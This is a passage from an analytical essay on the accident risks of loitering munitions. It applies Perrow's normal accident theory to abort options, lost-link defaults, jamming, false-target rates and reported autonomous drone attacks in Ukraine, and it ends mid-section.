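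Even at such speeds, an operator may see a reason to stop that the weapon cannot detect. The AGM-130 had been sent to attack a radar, and nothing on board could have recognised that a church was a reason to stop. Some people would still say that the operator adds nothing. Scharre mentions that a human–computer chess team is no better than the computer alone when there are only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, and that the person may even introduce errors. But chess software, unlike the AGM-130, has all the information relevant to its decision.

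The operator may also lose contact with the weapon during the dive. Even over flat ground, a weapon 100 km from its crew's antenna drops below the radio horizon at an altitude of roughly 500 metres. In a steep dive at 300 km/h, the operator would have no contact for the last six seconds. SkyStriker's two-second limit can apply only where the operator still has contact.

### One person, several weapons

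These calculations assume the operator is watching the right weapon at the right moment. Cummings tested how operators perform when they have several to watch. Her 42 subjects, all from the US Navy, used a two-screen simulator to monitor Tomahawks in flight and redirect them when an urgent new target appeared. They also received questions through a chat box, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. She told them repeatedly that the chat was their least important task.

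Many participants answered every question before turning to the urgent target. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after the alert. These people tended to score worse on a measure that combined the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The correlation was −0.29, so the habit accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores. She calls the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it. A ten-second delay may not matter much for a Tomahawk, which can fly more than 1,000 miles, but in the twelve-second dive it would leave two seconds for everything else.

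The number of missiles mattered too. Navy personnel in the simulator controlled 8, 12 or 16. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was going on. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. The finding about awareness is less certain, because Cummings's earlier analysis found no significant effect of workload on it. She suspected that her questions were not sensitive enough or that the chat box itself had distracted people.

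Performance also dropped markedly once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. This may be partly because drones then have to queue for the operator's attention. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue that any estimate of how many drones one person can handle must include the time each drone waits for attention, because the wait can itself cause a failure.

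Suppose each weapon needs a 30-second check about once every ten minutes, at random moments. If u is the share of time the operator is busy and s is the length of a check, the average wait is:

wait = s × u / (2 × (1 − u))

| Weapons per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait for a check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 14 | 70% | 35 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 135 seconds |

Going from 10 weapons to 18 makes the average wait for the operator's attention nine times as long. A circling weapon can wait if it has fuel, but a diving one cannot. Even with 10 weapons, the operator is busy half the time when another needs attention. A crew could reduce the danger by letting only one weapon dive at a time, though this would slow the attack.

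Software can help direct the operator's attention. In a simulation of drones crossing hazardous areas, a program used people's eye movements to predict when they were about to miss a danger. Its warnings halved the damage to the drones.

### What the operator can see

An operator with plenty of time may still approve a bad strike because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without properly checking it. Scharre blames "unwarranted trust" of this kind for the Patriot shootdowns. Before them, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed the radar.

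It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the operators' bias towards trusting the software and how much to their lack of other information. Even a sceptical operator would have had little evidence against the software's label for the Tornado. Better training might make operators more willing to disagree with the software, but it cannot give them the information they need to tell when the software is wrong.

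The F-15E officer had such a reason. He had been told there was a radar, but the picture straight from the missile's camera did not match. An operator can use the Mini Harpy's camera to check its radar seeker in the same way, because a fault in how the software sorts radio signals won't change what the camera shows. Suppose the software picks 20 wrong targets. If an operator with a separate picture catches 16 of them, four wrong strikes remain. An operator who sees only the software's label may let all 20 through.

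C-RAM, the American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, uses software to mark off the sky around friendly aircraft as a no-fire sector. A person then confirms that each target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre points out that the US Army designed C-RAM after the Patriot deaths. Bode and Watts warn that with loitering munitions, human control over particular targets may be "more nominal than meaningful", even where the maker promises an operator.

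### Looser coupling, more parts

A usable abort option loosens coupling because it adds time and choice between selecting a wrong target and hitting it. Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading after a sharp fall in prices. The first error may still happen, but it doesn't lead directly to another.

The same abort moves the weapon towards the complex side of Perrow's chart because it needs a radio link, a screen and a person with a task, and each can fail or interfere with the others. Cummings, for example, added her chat box as an unobtrusive way to measure workload and awareness, but it drew people's attention away from the missiles. She also cites the 1987 crash of an American airliner, which killed 154 people. Air traffic control interrupted the crew's checklist with an updated clearance. Both were ordinary parts of a safe flight,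 but the crew forgot to finish the list and took off with the flaps set wrongly.

The link is also a common-mode connection, because one jammer can cut off the video, the position reports and the abort command for every weapon nearby. Scharre notes that today's supervised defensive weapons sit on crewed ships, vehicles and bases, where somebody can physically switch them off. A remote crew has to do this through software, and a single hack could cause wrong attacks and block the command to stop them.

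On balance, the abort option is worth having, provided the crew launches as if it might fail. If it does fail, they are no worse off than a Harpy crew, who never had one, unless they relied on it and searched near a village they would otherwise have avoided.

### When the weapon loses contact

Designers have to decide what the weapon does if it loses contact with its operator. Scharre describes three default responses to lost contact for uncrewed vehicles.

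| Default | What the vehicle may do without contact | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Attack only targets a person has already approved; defend itself only by non-lethal means | Nobody can approve new targets or call off approved attacks |
| Fail-dangerous | The same, but with limited lethal force in self-defence | Software also decides when the vehicle is under attack and may shoot back |
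| Fail-deadly | Attack new targets that nobody has approved, and defend itself with lethal force | A supervised vehicle becomes a fully autonomous weapon |

The term "fail-safe" overstates the safety of this default, since the vehicle still attacks an approved target even if a school bus has since stopped beside it. Elsewhere in the same study, Scharre uses the term for a weapon that halts its attacks when it loses contact. The difference is large for a loitering munition. If the AGM-130 had lost contact in its last twelve seconds, a rule to continue would have sent it towards the church, while a rule to halt would have turned it away, if it had somewhere safe to go. The fail-dangerous default hardly applies to a single-use weapon, because it could only defend itself by using its one warhead.

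With a fail-deadly default, jamming a weapon causes it to start choosing its own targets, and the jammer may belong to the weapon's own side. CSIS reports that Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, described friendly jamming that frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones. A fail-deadly weapon in that airspace could begin selecting targets close to the troops who launched it. Scharre accepts that this default may sometimes pose less overall risk to friendly forces, but he wants militaries to consider the risks of hacking and accidents before choosing it.

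A buyer would need to know a weapon's default to judge its abort function, but Watts and Bode's detailed catalogue has no field for the default.

### Can a crew rely on a link under jamming?

Many soldiers think a weapon that depends on its operator is of little use in a heavily jammed area. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A weapon diving at 300 km/h crosses that distance in 2.4 to 3.6 seconds. A drone that needs a pilot loses the pilot's control just before it reaches the target.

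Frontline operators told CSIS that on most missions, small, cheap attack drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time. CSIS reports that software that takes over the final approach raises the rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a crew needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The size of the gain is uncertain because CSIS got its information from Ukrainian officers and from manufacturers, some of whom sell this software. But some gain is very likely, since the software removes the need for a signal during the final approach, where the signal is worst.

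A weapon that halted whenever it lost contact would lose that gain, because any tank with a portable jammer would be safe from it. This is a strong argument against halting as a general rule, and it explains why designers let a drone stay locked on after losing the signal. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, can lock on from 1 km away and, according to CSIS, operate by itself for up to 3 km.

It is a much weaker argument for letting the weapon choose its own target. In the final-approach systems that CSIS describes, the operator confirms the target before the software takes over. If jamming then prevents an abort, a person has still chosen the target, as under Scharre's fail-safe default. To justify a fail-deadly weapon, a military would have to show that it needs to hit targets that nobody could have approved before contact was lost. Scharre finds it unclear how necessary that is.

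His broader reply is that some communication can remain possible in a contested area. Capable militaries have radios that resist jamming, though with less range and capacity. Someone in a nearby vehicle could therefore approve targets, which takes little data if the weapon sends a still picture instead of continuous video. The US Marines have tried something close to this. The War Zone's *Marines Handoff Loitering Munition Control Between Air, Sea, Land Platforms* describes how a crew can launch a weapon and pass control of it to people nearer the target, who keep a direct line of sight to it and don't need a satellite.

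Scharre wrote in 2016, before the intense jamming in Ukraine, but the short range of the portable jammers partly supports him. A nearby controller may keep contact with the weapon until the last few hundred metres, which is enough to approve or refuse a target but not to call off the attack two seconds before impact. Long-range jammers are harder to overcome, and the people in the nearby vehicle are themselves exposed to attack.

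Some would deliberately cut the link to keep hackers out. Scharre thinks this would be a strange choice, because an enemy could still plant malicious software during maintenance, for example on a USB stick, and the crew would then have no way to regain control.

His reply works less well over long distances. INSS puts the limit for a link to a ground station at about 200 km, while some loitering munitions can fly 2,500 km. The crew can approve a fixed target, such as a fuel depot, before launch. If the weapon is searching for mobile launchers far behind the front, a friendly vehicle is unlikely to be nearby, so the crew must depend on a satellite link or let the weapon select its own target.

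## How the four settings combine, and what the chart can show

How much a crew needs an abort option depends on the other three settings. The crew barely needs one for a missile that reaches a known radar in four minutes, but badly needs one for a weapon that spends nine hours over a busy district. The table shows what happens when a commander loosens one setting and keeps the others fixed.

| Change | Interactive complexity | Coupling |
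|---|---|---|
| Widen the target class | Rises, because more kinds of object can trigger an attack | Little change, unless the class also decides which attacks need a person's approval |
| Enlarge the search area | Rises, because planners know less about each place | No change until the area extends beyond the crew's radio link, then tighter |
| Lengthen the flight | Rises, because people and vehicles arrive after the last check | Looser with a working link, tighter without one |
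| Remove the abort option | Mixed: fewer parts can fail, but the crew usually loses its view of the target too | Tighter |

### Trading one setting for another

In an area A with no real target, the chance of a false target attack is 1 − e^(−αA), where α is the rate of false target attacks per unit area searched. A commander who halves α and doubles the area therefore leaves that chance unchanged.

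An abort option changes the exponent as well. Suppose the operator catches a share q of the false attacks, and the weapon goes back to searching after each wave-off. A share 1 − q of the false attacks still gets through, so they now occur at a rate of α(1 − q) per square kilometre:

chance of a false target attack = 1 − e^(−α(1 − q)A)

With an α of 0.01 and an area of 50 square kilometres, an operator who catches 80% of the mistakes reduces the exponent from 0.5 to 0.1 and the chance of a false target attack from about 39% to about 10%.

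The weapon also becomes more likely to hit a real target. If there is one in the area and the software recognises it 80% of the time, the chance of hitting it rises from 63% to 76%, because the weapon less often hits something else first. Operators will sometimes refuse a real target by mistake, but they would have to refuse more than about one in six before the chance fell below the 63% achieved without them.

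A commander may be tempted to use up this safety margin by searching more ground. With the operator's help, the weapon can search 250 square kilometres at the same 39% risk it ran over 50 square kilometres without help. But if the link fails and the weapon carries on alone, it searches the larger area without the help that kept the risk at 39%.

| Search area | Chance of a false target attack, link working | Chance if the link fails |
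|---|---|---|
| 50 km² | 10% | 39% |
| 250 km² | 39% | 92% |

If the link fails in one out of four flights, the overall chance is 17% for the smaller area and 52% for the larger. So a commander should choose an area where the risk would be tolerable without the abort.

Flight time also adds to the exponent. In the earlier example of arriving lorries, a nine-hour flight led to an average of 0.09 attacks on new arrivals. Adding that to the 0.5 from the ground search raises the chance of a false target attack from 39% to 45%, or to 11% if the operator can abort. The abort option and a narrower target class each reduce both sources of error.

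But q depends on the other three settings as well as on the operator. It falls to zero beyond radio range, and it probably drops in the eighth hour of a dull watch and when the target class includes vehicles that look civilian on video. Loosening any of these settings can therefore weaken the abort just when the crew needs it more.

### One weapon in four configurations

The table gives invented figures for a notional radar-hunting weapon as a commander changes its settings. α is 0.01 for the narrow target class and 0.03 for the broad one. The last column assumes no real target is present.

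| Configuration | Target class | Area | Flight | Abort | Chance of a false target attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a known radar | One type of radar | 1 km² | 4.5 minutes | None | 1% |
| Supervised loiterer | One type of radar | 50 km² | 50 minutes | Operator catches 80% of mistakes | 10% |
| Unsupervised loiterer | One type of radar | 50 km² | 50 minutes | None | 39% |
| Long-flying loiterer | Many types of radar | 50 km² | 9 hours | None | At least 78% |

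The missile belongs with Perrow's dams in the linear and tightly coupled quadrant. Nobody can stop it after launch, but its crew know which radar they are shooting at and can find out what is next to the radar, so little can surprise them.

The supervised loiterer is more complex and more loosely coupled, which puts it nearer the universities on the chart. It is more complex because it searches fifty times as much ground and needs a radio link and an attentive operator, either of which can fail. While it circles, the crew can refuse a target or wait for a better view, so its coupling is loose, but the coupling tightens once it dives.

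On these figures, the loosely coupled weapon is about ten times as likely as the tightly coupled missile to hit the wrong target. This is consistent with Perrow, who thought tight coupling was most dangerous in complex systems. The difference means that a crew cannot judge a weapon's accident risk by its abort option alone.

Removing the abort option moves the weapon up the chart towards nuclear plants. The target class, search area and flight time haven't changed, so the move is almost entirely an increase in coupling. The effect on complexity is debatable. Removing the radio and the operator makes the system simpler if complexity depends only on the number of parts, but more complex if it also depends on visibility, because the crew can no longer see what the seeker has found. The loss of visibility seems to matter more, since the crew can't understand an encounter in time if they can't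 see it.

The long-flying loiterer lies furthest into the complex and tightly coupled corner of the chart. Its longer list of radars triples α, which raises the chance of a false target attack to 78%, not counting any transmitter that starts up during the nine hours. A flaw that the crew discovers just after launch may now go uncorrected for nine hours instead of 50 minutes, although the munition's dive is no faster than before.

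### What the enemy can change

The commander's choices hold only until the enemy responds. Scharre distinguishes spoofing, which feeds a system false data, from behavioural hacking, which exploits the system's predictable reactions. A decoy transmitter does some of both and raises α.

Suppose the enemy scatters five decoys over the 50 square kilometres, and each has a 60% chance of passing as a real radar. This raises α from 0.01 to 0.07, and the chance that the weapon attacks something other than a real radar rises from 39% to 97%. Decoys beside houses draw the weapon towards people, but decoys in empty fields protect bystanders by using up the warhead, so the chance of an attack on one of the original false targets falls to about 14%.

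If jamming removes the abort option and the supervised loiterer continues alone, it goes from 10% back to 39%. The weapon's own side may also remove that option deliberately. UNIDIR points out that a commander who wants surprise may value radio silence more than an operator's ability to monitor the weapon and shut it down.

A radar crew can also prolong the search by switching off its radar. A silent radar has the same effect on the search as an absent one, so the chance of a false target attack in the 50 square kilometre search rises from 25% to 39%. A weapon with fuel left then keeps circling while other transmitters appear and disappear.

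Estimates of α from peacetime trials are therefore likely to be too low, and the enemy has good reason to keep them out of date. A less predictable weapon would be harder to trick, and UNIDIR expects commanders to want this, but the crew also relies on being able to predict what the weapon will do.

### Twenty weapons with the same software

If a commander sends out twenty of the unsupervised loiterers, each to a separate area of 50 square kilometres with no real target, each has a 39% chance of making a false target attack. On average, about eight will make one. If the errors are independent, the number will usually be between four and twelve, and it will reach fifteen or more in about one in 750 such operations.

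Shared software makes the weapons' mistakes happen together. Suppose a flaw appears only when a new model of civilian radar is transmitting, which happens one day in three. On those days each weapon has a 90% chance of a false target attack, and on other days the chance is 14%. The average is still 39%, so the expected number of false target attacks is still about eight. But on the days when the radar is transmitting, about 18 of the twenty weapons hit the wrong target, and the overall chance of fifteen or more false target attacks rises from one in 750 to about one in three. A commander who knew only the average would have no warning of this.

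Scharre gives an example of a flaw that affected several machines at once. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computer systems shut down. Everybody knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

He thinks people are much less likely to fail together, because different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions. The argument is good when there are twenty operators, each with a camera, but weaker if all twenty see only a label from the same software and have learned to trust it.

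If the crew launched in small groups, sending five weapons first and checking what they had hit, a bad day would result in four or five wrong strikes instead of 18. This takes longer and warns the enemy, and it works only if somebody can see the results.

### Weapons that check each other

Designers could instead have the munitions check one another's identifications. Dunkel's (2002) US Air Force thesis, *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, which Jacques supervised, simulated eight munitions searching together. In one version, each munition attacked whatever it had identified by itself. In another, the munitions attacked an object only after further looks, by the same munition or others, had confirmed what it was. The table gives average results for a warhead that destroys its target half the time.

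| α per km² | Targets destroyed, acting alone | Targets destroyed, with confirmation | False target attacks, acting alone | False target attacks, with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 1.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.79 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 2.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 3.72 | 0.41 |

Confirmation cut false target attacks by about 90%. It also led the munitions to destroy slightly fewer targets when α was below 0.005, because they spent time on second looks, but more when α was above 0.005, because they wasted fewer warheads.

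The benefit to bystanders is the more robust of these results. Dunkel's first set of runs also showed few false target attacks with confirmation, but no gain in targets destroyed. That gain appeared after he changed how the munitions selected actions and which results he optimised.

Jacques found a similar pattern with two munitions following the same path. When the warhead was 80% effective and α was 0.005, requiring confirmation reduced the chance of destroying the target from 72% to 70%. At an α of 0.05, it raised the chance from 20% to 49%.

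Both simulations overstate the benefit of confirmation if the munitions share a flaw. Dunkel's software classified objects by a random draw that ignored the viewing angle, so an object misclassified on one look could be classified correctly on the next. In Jacques's example of correlated errors, a second munition repeats a mistake 14.5% of the time. At that rate, confirmation would reduce the 39% chance in the 50 square kilometre search to about 7%. If the software always misread the civilian radar in the same way, every munition would confirm the error and the chance would stay at 39%.

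Confirmation loosens coupling within a single attack by adding a pause between selecting an object and diving on it, but it tightens coupling across the group because each munition now depends on the others' reports. Dunkel assumed that every message got through. In a real attack, jamming could leave each munition without an answer, and its designers would have to decide whether it then attacks alone.

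Dunkel also tested a riskier arrangement, in which munitions shared targets without confirming them. He worried that one munition's mistake would spread through the network. In the first runs, sharing did not clearly change the number of false target attacks. In the later runs, at an α of 0.02, the best settings his method found stopped the munitions from attacking anything.

UNIDIR warns that backups generally make a system more complex and less transparent, and encourage people to take more risks. Dunkel's figures show that a backup can still be well worth having. But the warning about risk-taking still applies, because a commander who trusts confirmation may use it to justify a larger search area, just as a commander who trusts the abort option may.

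### Is a mistaken attack a normal accident?

Critics could say that most of these mistakes fall outside Perrow's normal accident theory. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarises the distinction as whether the designers anticipated the interaction between the failures. If a weapon mistakes a lorry for a launcher at about the rate its makers measured, the error was expected and the accident is not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, however terrible the result.

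This is largely right, and the formulas above describe errors of that kind. A normal accident would instead combine several events. For example, a radar switches off, so the weapon returns to circling. Jamming has shifted its position by a kilometre, and a friendly jammer has cut the video. A harbour radar just outside the intended area then starts transmitting on a listed frequency. Planners might have prepared for each of these events but never considered them together.

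The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 included both kinds. The software misidentified the British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, an error testers already knew it could make, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. Nobody had corrected the problem or told the operators about it in training.

Nine days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18. After the Tornado's crew died, commanders had kept Patriot batteries on standby as a precaution. One battery's screen then showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce these "ghost tracks". The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for the missile, but because the battery was in automatic firing mode, this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor hit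 the F/A-18. According to Scharre, investigators never established why it homed in on that aircraft.

Ding accepts that this second case fits Perrow's theory best. The chart is therefore useful for only some accidents, perhaps a minority. The four settings limit the damage from both kinds of accident, because a weapon confined to a small area for a short time can do less harm whatever has gone wrong.

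### Blaming the way militaries buy software

Ding's main argument is that accident theories focus on too late a stage in a weapon's life. American contractors have usually followed the waterfall model, in which they fix the requirements at the start, write the software, and let soldiers try it near the end, when changing the design costs too much.

His earliest main case is the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. An engineer had pressed unsuccessfully for the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out during the fight by comparing altitude readings.

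Ding contrasts this with the Kabul airlift of August 2021, which used planning software that an Air Force team had developed with constant user feedback. When the rush of flights overloaded the software, the team made several fixes within 12 hours, and the operation eventually directed 2,627 flights. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one 17-day operation, and the software planned flights and did not choose targets. All of Ding's cases are also American.

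Ding's argument about procurement is fairly strong for loitering munitions. Designers and buyers decide years before any launch whether the crew can read the list of targets, what the weapon does when it loses contact, and whether it has an abort. A commander can choose only among the settings they provide. Ding does not think this refutes Perrow, since bad procurement can leave a military with a complex, tightly coupled weapon.

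Another of his examples shows why the settings matter even when procurement is to blame. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting. A limit on running time would have contained the flaw without the fix. A limit on loiter duration can likewise contain errors that build up in flight.

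Better organisation might also make accidents rarer than Perrow expected. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. By 2003 it had lost only one more, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Scharre doubts that autonomous weapons could match this record across many different units and countries. It looks especially hard for loitering munitions, because each one flies to its target only once, whereas a submarine crew can learn from years of near misses in the same boat.

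### One small warhead

A single loitering munition would do far less harm than the disasters that concerned Perrow. If that were the whole risk, ordinary safety engineering would probably be a better guide than a theory of disasters.

This objection weakens as the number of munitions or encounters grows. Scharre imagines a weapon that tests show has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side. Even that low rate could mean hundreds of such attacks in a campaign with millions of encounters. Twenty munitions with a shared flaw pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

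A single warhead can also matter because of what it hits and when. During a crisis, a radar across a border may match the weapon's target list, but the government may badly want to avoid destroying it. The seeker would have made no error, and α would not include the attack. The other side's response would depend little on the size of the explosion.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Scharre admits that no one can know what Petrov's superiors would have done with a different report. But Petrov had a few minutes to choose what to report, and the crew of a weapon that attacks without approval has no such time or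 choice.

Events may move faster still if both sides use such weapons. Scharre compares this with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell nearly 10% within minutes and competing trading programs worsened the fall, if they did not cause it. Stock exchanges can halt trading after a sharp drop, but nobody can do the same for two opposing armies, so each would have to build pauses into its own weapons. The case for applying Perrow's theory to loitering munitions is therefore stronger for a fleet, or for a crisis, than for one weapon in a war already under way.

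### A chart without units

The lack of units is a harder objection to answer. Hopkins calls the theory's concepts ill-defined, and the critics Sammarco cites say much the same. The chart can show that removing the abort tightens coupling, but not by how much. When a change moves a weapon in opposite directions on the two axes, as adding an abort can, the chart can't show whether the result is safer. The formula can, at least for measured errors (39% without the abort and 10% with it).

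*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that the absence of a normal accident so far never rules out a future one. A manufacturer could fly a weapon for ten years without an accident, and a follower of Perrow could still say that one was coming. This is a serious weakness in a theory that calls accidents inevitable, but a smaller problem for the narrower claim that certain settings make surprises more likely or leave less time to deal with them.

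Trials could test that claim. Before each flight, planners would list everything in the area that they thought might fool the seeker. The weapon would then search without a warhead and record what it would have attacked. If the lists missed a greater share of the weapon's mistakes with larger areas, longer flights and broader target classes, that would be evidence that these settings increase complexity. If the share stayed the same, the larger settings would only be producing more of the errors that planners already expect, and α would describe the danger better than Perrow's chart.

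## What combat use has shown

Russia and Ukraine have both reportedly used loitering munitions whose software chose the final target. Published accounts of these attacks usually identify the intended target and indicate whether anyone could have stopped the weapon. They seldom give the size of the search area or the length of the search, so outsiders usually have to guess both.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

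On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators believe nobody was steering it. Most public information about the attack comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises.

The Molniya is a small foam and plywood aircraft that Russian volunteers first built in garages. The standard version has a declared range of up to 40 km and needs an operator and a radio link, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Even this version has simple homing software. CSIS explains that once the operator locks on to a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognising what the object is.

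The Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas. Investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where its software looks for an object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. On 6 July the drone crashed into a wall before reaching its target, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building near the petrol station.

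If the investigators are right, the search area was a single petrol station and the target class was a civilian object. The flight time is unpublished, but a weapon with a preset destination does little searching. Nobody could abort the attack. These settings put the drone in the linear and tightly coupled quadrant of Perrow's chart, close to a missile fired at a known radar.

There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. Russia also uses drones that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. But these Molniyas carried small Nvidia computers, and Ukrainian experts say they found terrain images in one that it could use to stay on course. A drone would hardly need those images if a pilot were watching through a cable.

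The evidence that the software chose its own target is weaker. Terrain images could guide a drone to a preset point without the software choosing a target. The claim about propane tanks depends on the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code, which they say showed what the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. The fatal flight is no evidence for this because the drone hit a wall first.

Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wrecks of two other AI-equipped Molniyas, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars. The wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Meduza's summary says the experts examined the computer of "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", but The Insider says the computers were recovered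 from other drones. It is therefore unclear whether anyone outside Russia has read the software of the drone that killed the three people.

Opinion on the case was divided by late August. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. A day later, Euronews' *UN and Red Cross warn risks have intensified* (2026) said there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons. Both positions are defensible, because there is much better evidence that the drone flew without an operator than that it selected a target.

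Hitting the wall was a navigation failure, which Perrow would call a component failure, so the deaths were probably not an accident of target selection. The false target attack rate, α, would not include it, because the software did not mistake one object for another. Somebody had already chosen to attack a petrol station, and a direct hit on its propane tanks might have killed more people. With a working link, an operator could have called off the attack, but might equally have steered around the building and into the tanks.

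Other attacks also suggest that Russian forces were deliberately targeting petrol stations. Russian troops used another AI-guided drone, the V2U, against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). On 9 July, a drone attack on another petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed one person and wounded three, according to UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026). No published report on that attack shows whether a person or software was guiding the drone.

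Russia can also launch these weapons in large numbers. *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that Russia typically launches up to ten of the new Molniyas, according to Ukrainian units that intercepted them in late June. CSIS cites a report of about 2,200 launches of the operator-guided Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet. If Russia replaced a tenth of those Molniyas with the autonomous version, it would launch about 220 autonomous Molniyas a month, and all of them could share the same recognition or navigation errors.

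### The V2U loses its modem

The V2U is another small Russian loitering munition, with a 2.9 kg warhead. It entered combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*. By mid-May, the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day. He gave its range as both 40 to 60 km and 80 km, and a petrol-engined version reportedly flies farther. Its usual search area and loiter time are not public.

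The V2U is a rare case in which outsiders can track a change to a weapon's abort option. Examples that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems that let an operator fly them manually. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Removing the modem leaves Ukraine with no control signal to jam, but the V2U's crew can no longer see what it has found or abort its attack. The loss of the abort option makes the V2U more tightly coupled on Perrow's chart.

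It would be very useful to know whether mistakes became more common afterwards. But nobody has published a count for either version.

The best-known V2U attack happened while the drones still had modems. In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven of them attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. He said they apparently detected vehicles near a parcel company's depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then dived. CSIS describes what appears to be the same attack and adds that the drones had left a preplanned mission. That would be a striking failure of control, but it is hard to establish whether they left the mission without knowing what the Russian crew had planned.

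Long War Journal suggests that the software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or that the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. Under the first explanation, this was an unintended engagement. Under the second, the weapons worked as designed and the fault lay in the target class. An operator could also have intervened through the modem, since early V2Us allowed manual control.

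The circling would have given such an operator time to look at the target. The later V2Us have no link, so their crews could not use a pause like that.

Flying in a group also adds complexity. CSIS suggests that the drones recognise one another by coloured markings on their wings, and that when air defences hit one, the others evade and regroup. It acknowledges that it inferred the purpose of the markings from images. If it is right, each drone's behaviour depends partly on what it detects the others doing, so testing a single drone would reveal little about how seven would react to a crowded market.

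### What does a V2U recognise?

CSIS's account of the V2U's software seems inconsistent. It reports that the drone runs a trained YOLOv5 network, a widely used program that draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels each one with a category from its training, such as "car" or "person". But CSIS also says that the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by "contrast, shape, and motion rather than semantic classification". Semantic classification means assigning objects to meaningful categories, as YOLOv5 normally does.

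The difference affects how well a crew can predict an attack. With a trained detector, the target class is a list of categories, and the crew could in principle remove "person" from the list or require a higher confidence score before an attack. If the drone reacts only to contrast and movement, the target class is close to "anything conspicuous that moves", which might include a tractor or a market crowd.

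Both descriptions could be partly right. YOLOv5 works on one picture at a time and doesn't detect motion, so the V2U may use it to find an object and a simpler program to follow that object during the dive. CSIS also describes the standard Molniya's final approach in terms of contrast and motion. With both programs, the V2U would have a definite target class but could still switch to the wrong object during the dive, for example if a brighter vehicle crossed in front of the intended one.

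### Ukraine's test with ten drones

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous attack drones in combat two years earlier. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of a Ukrainian drone company. The test took place near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

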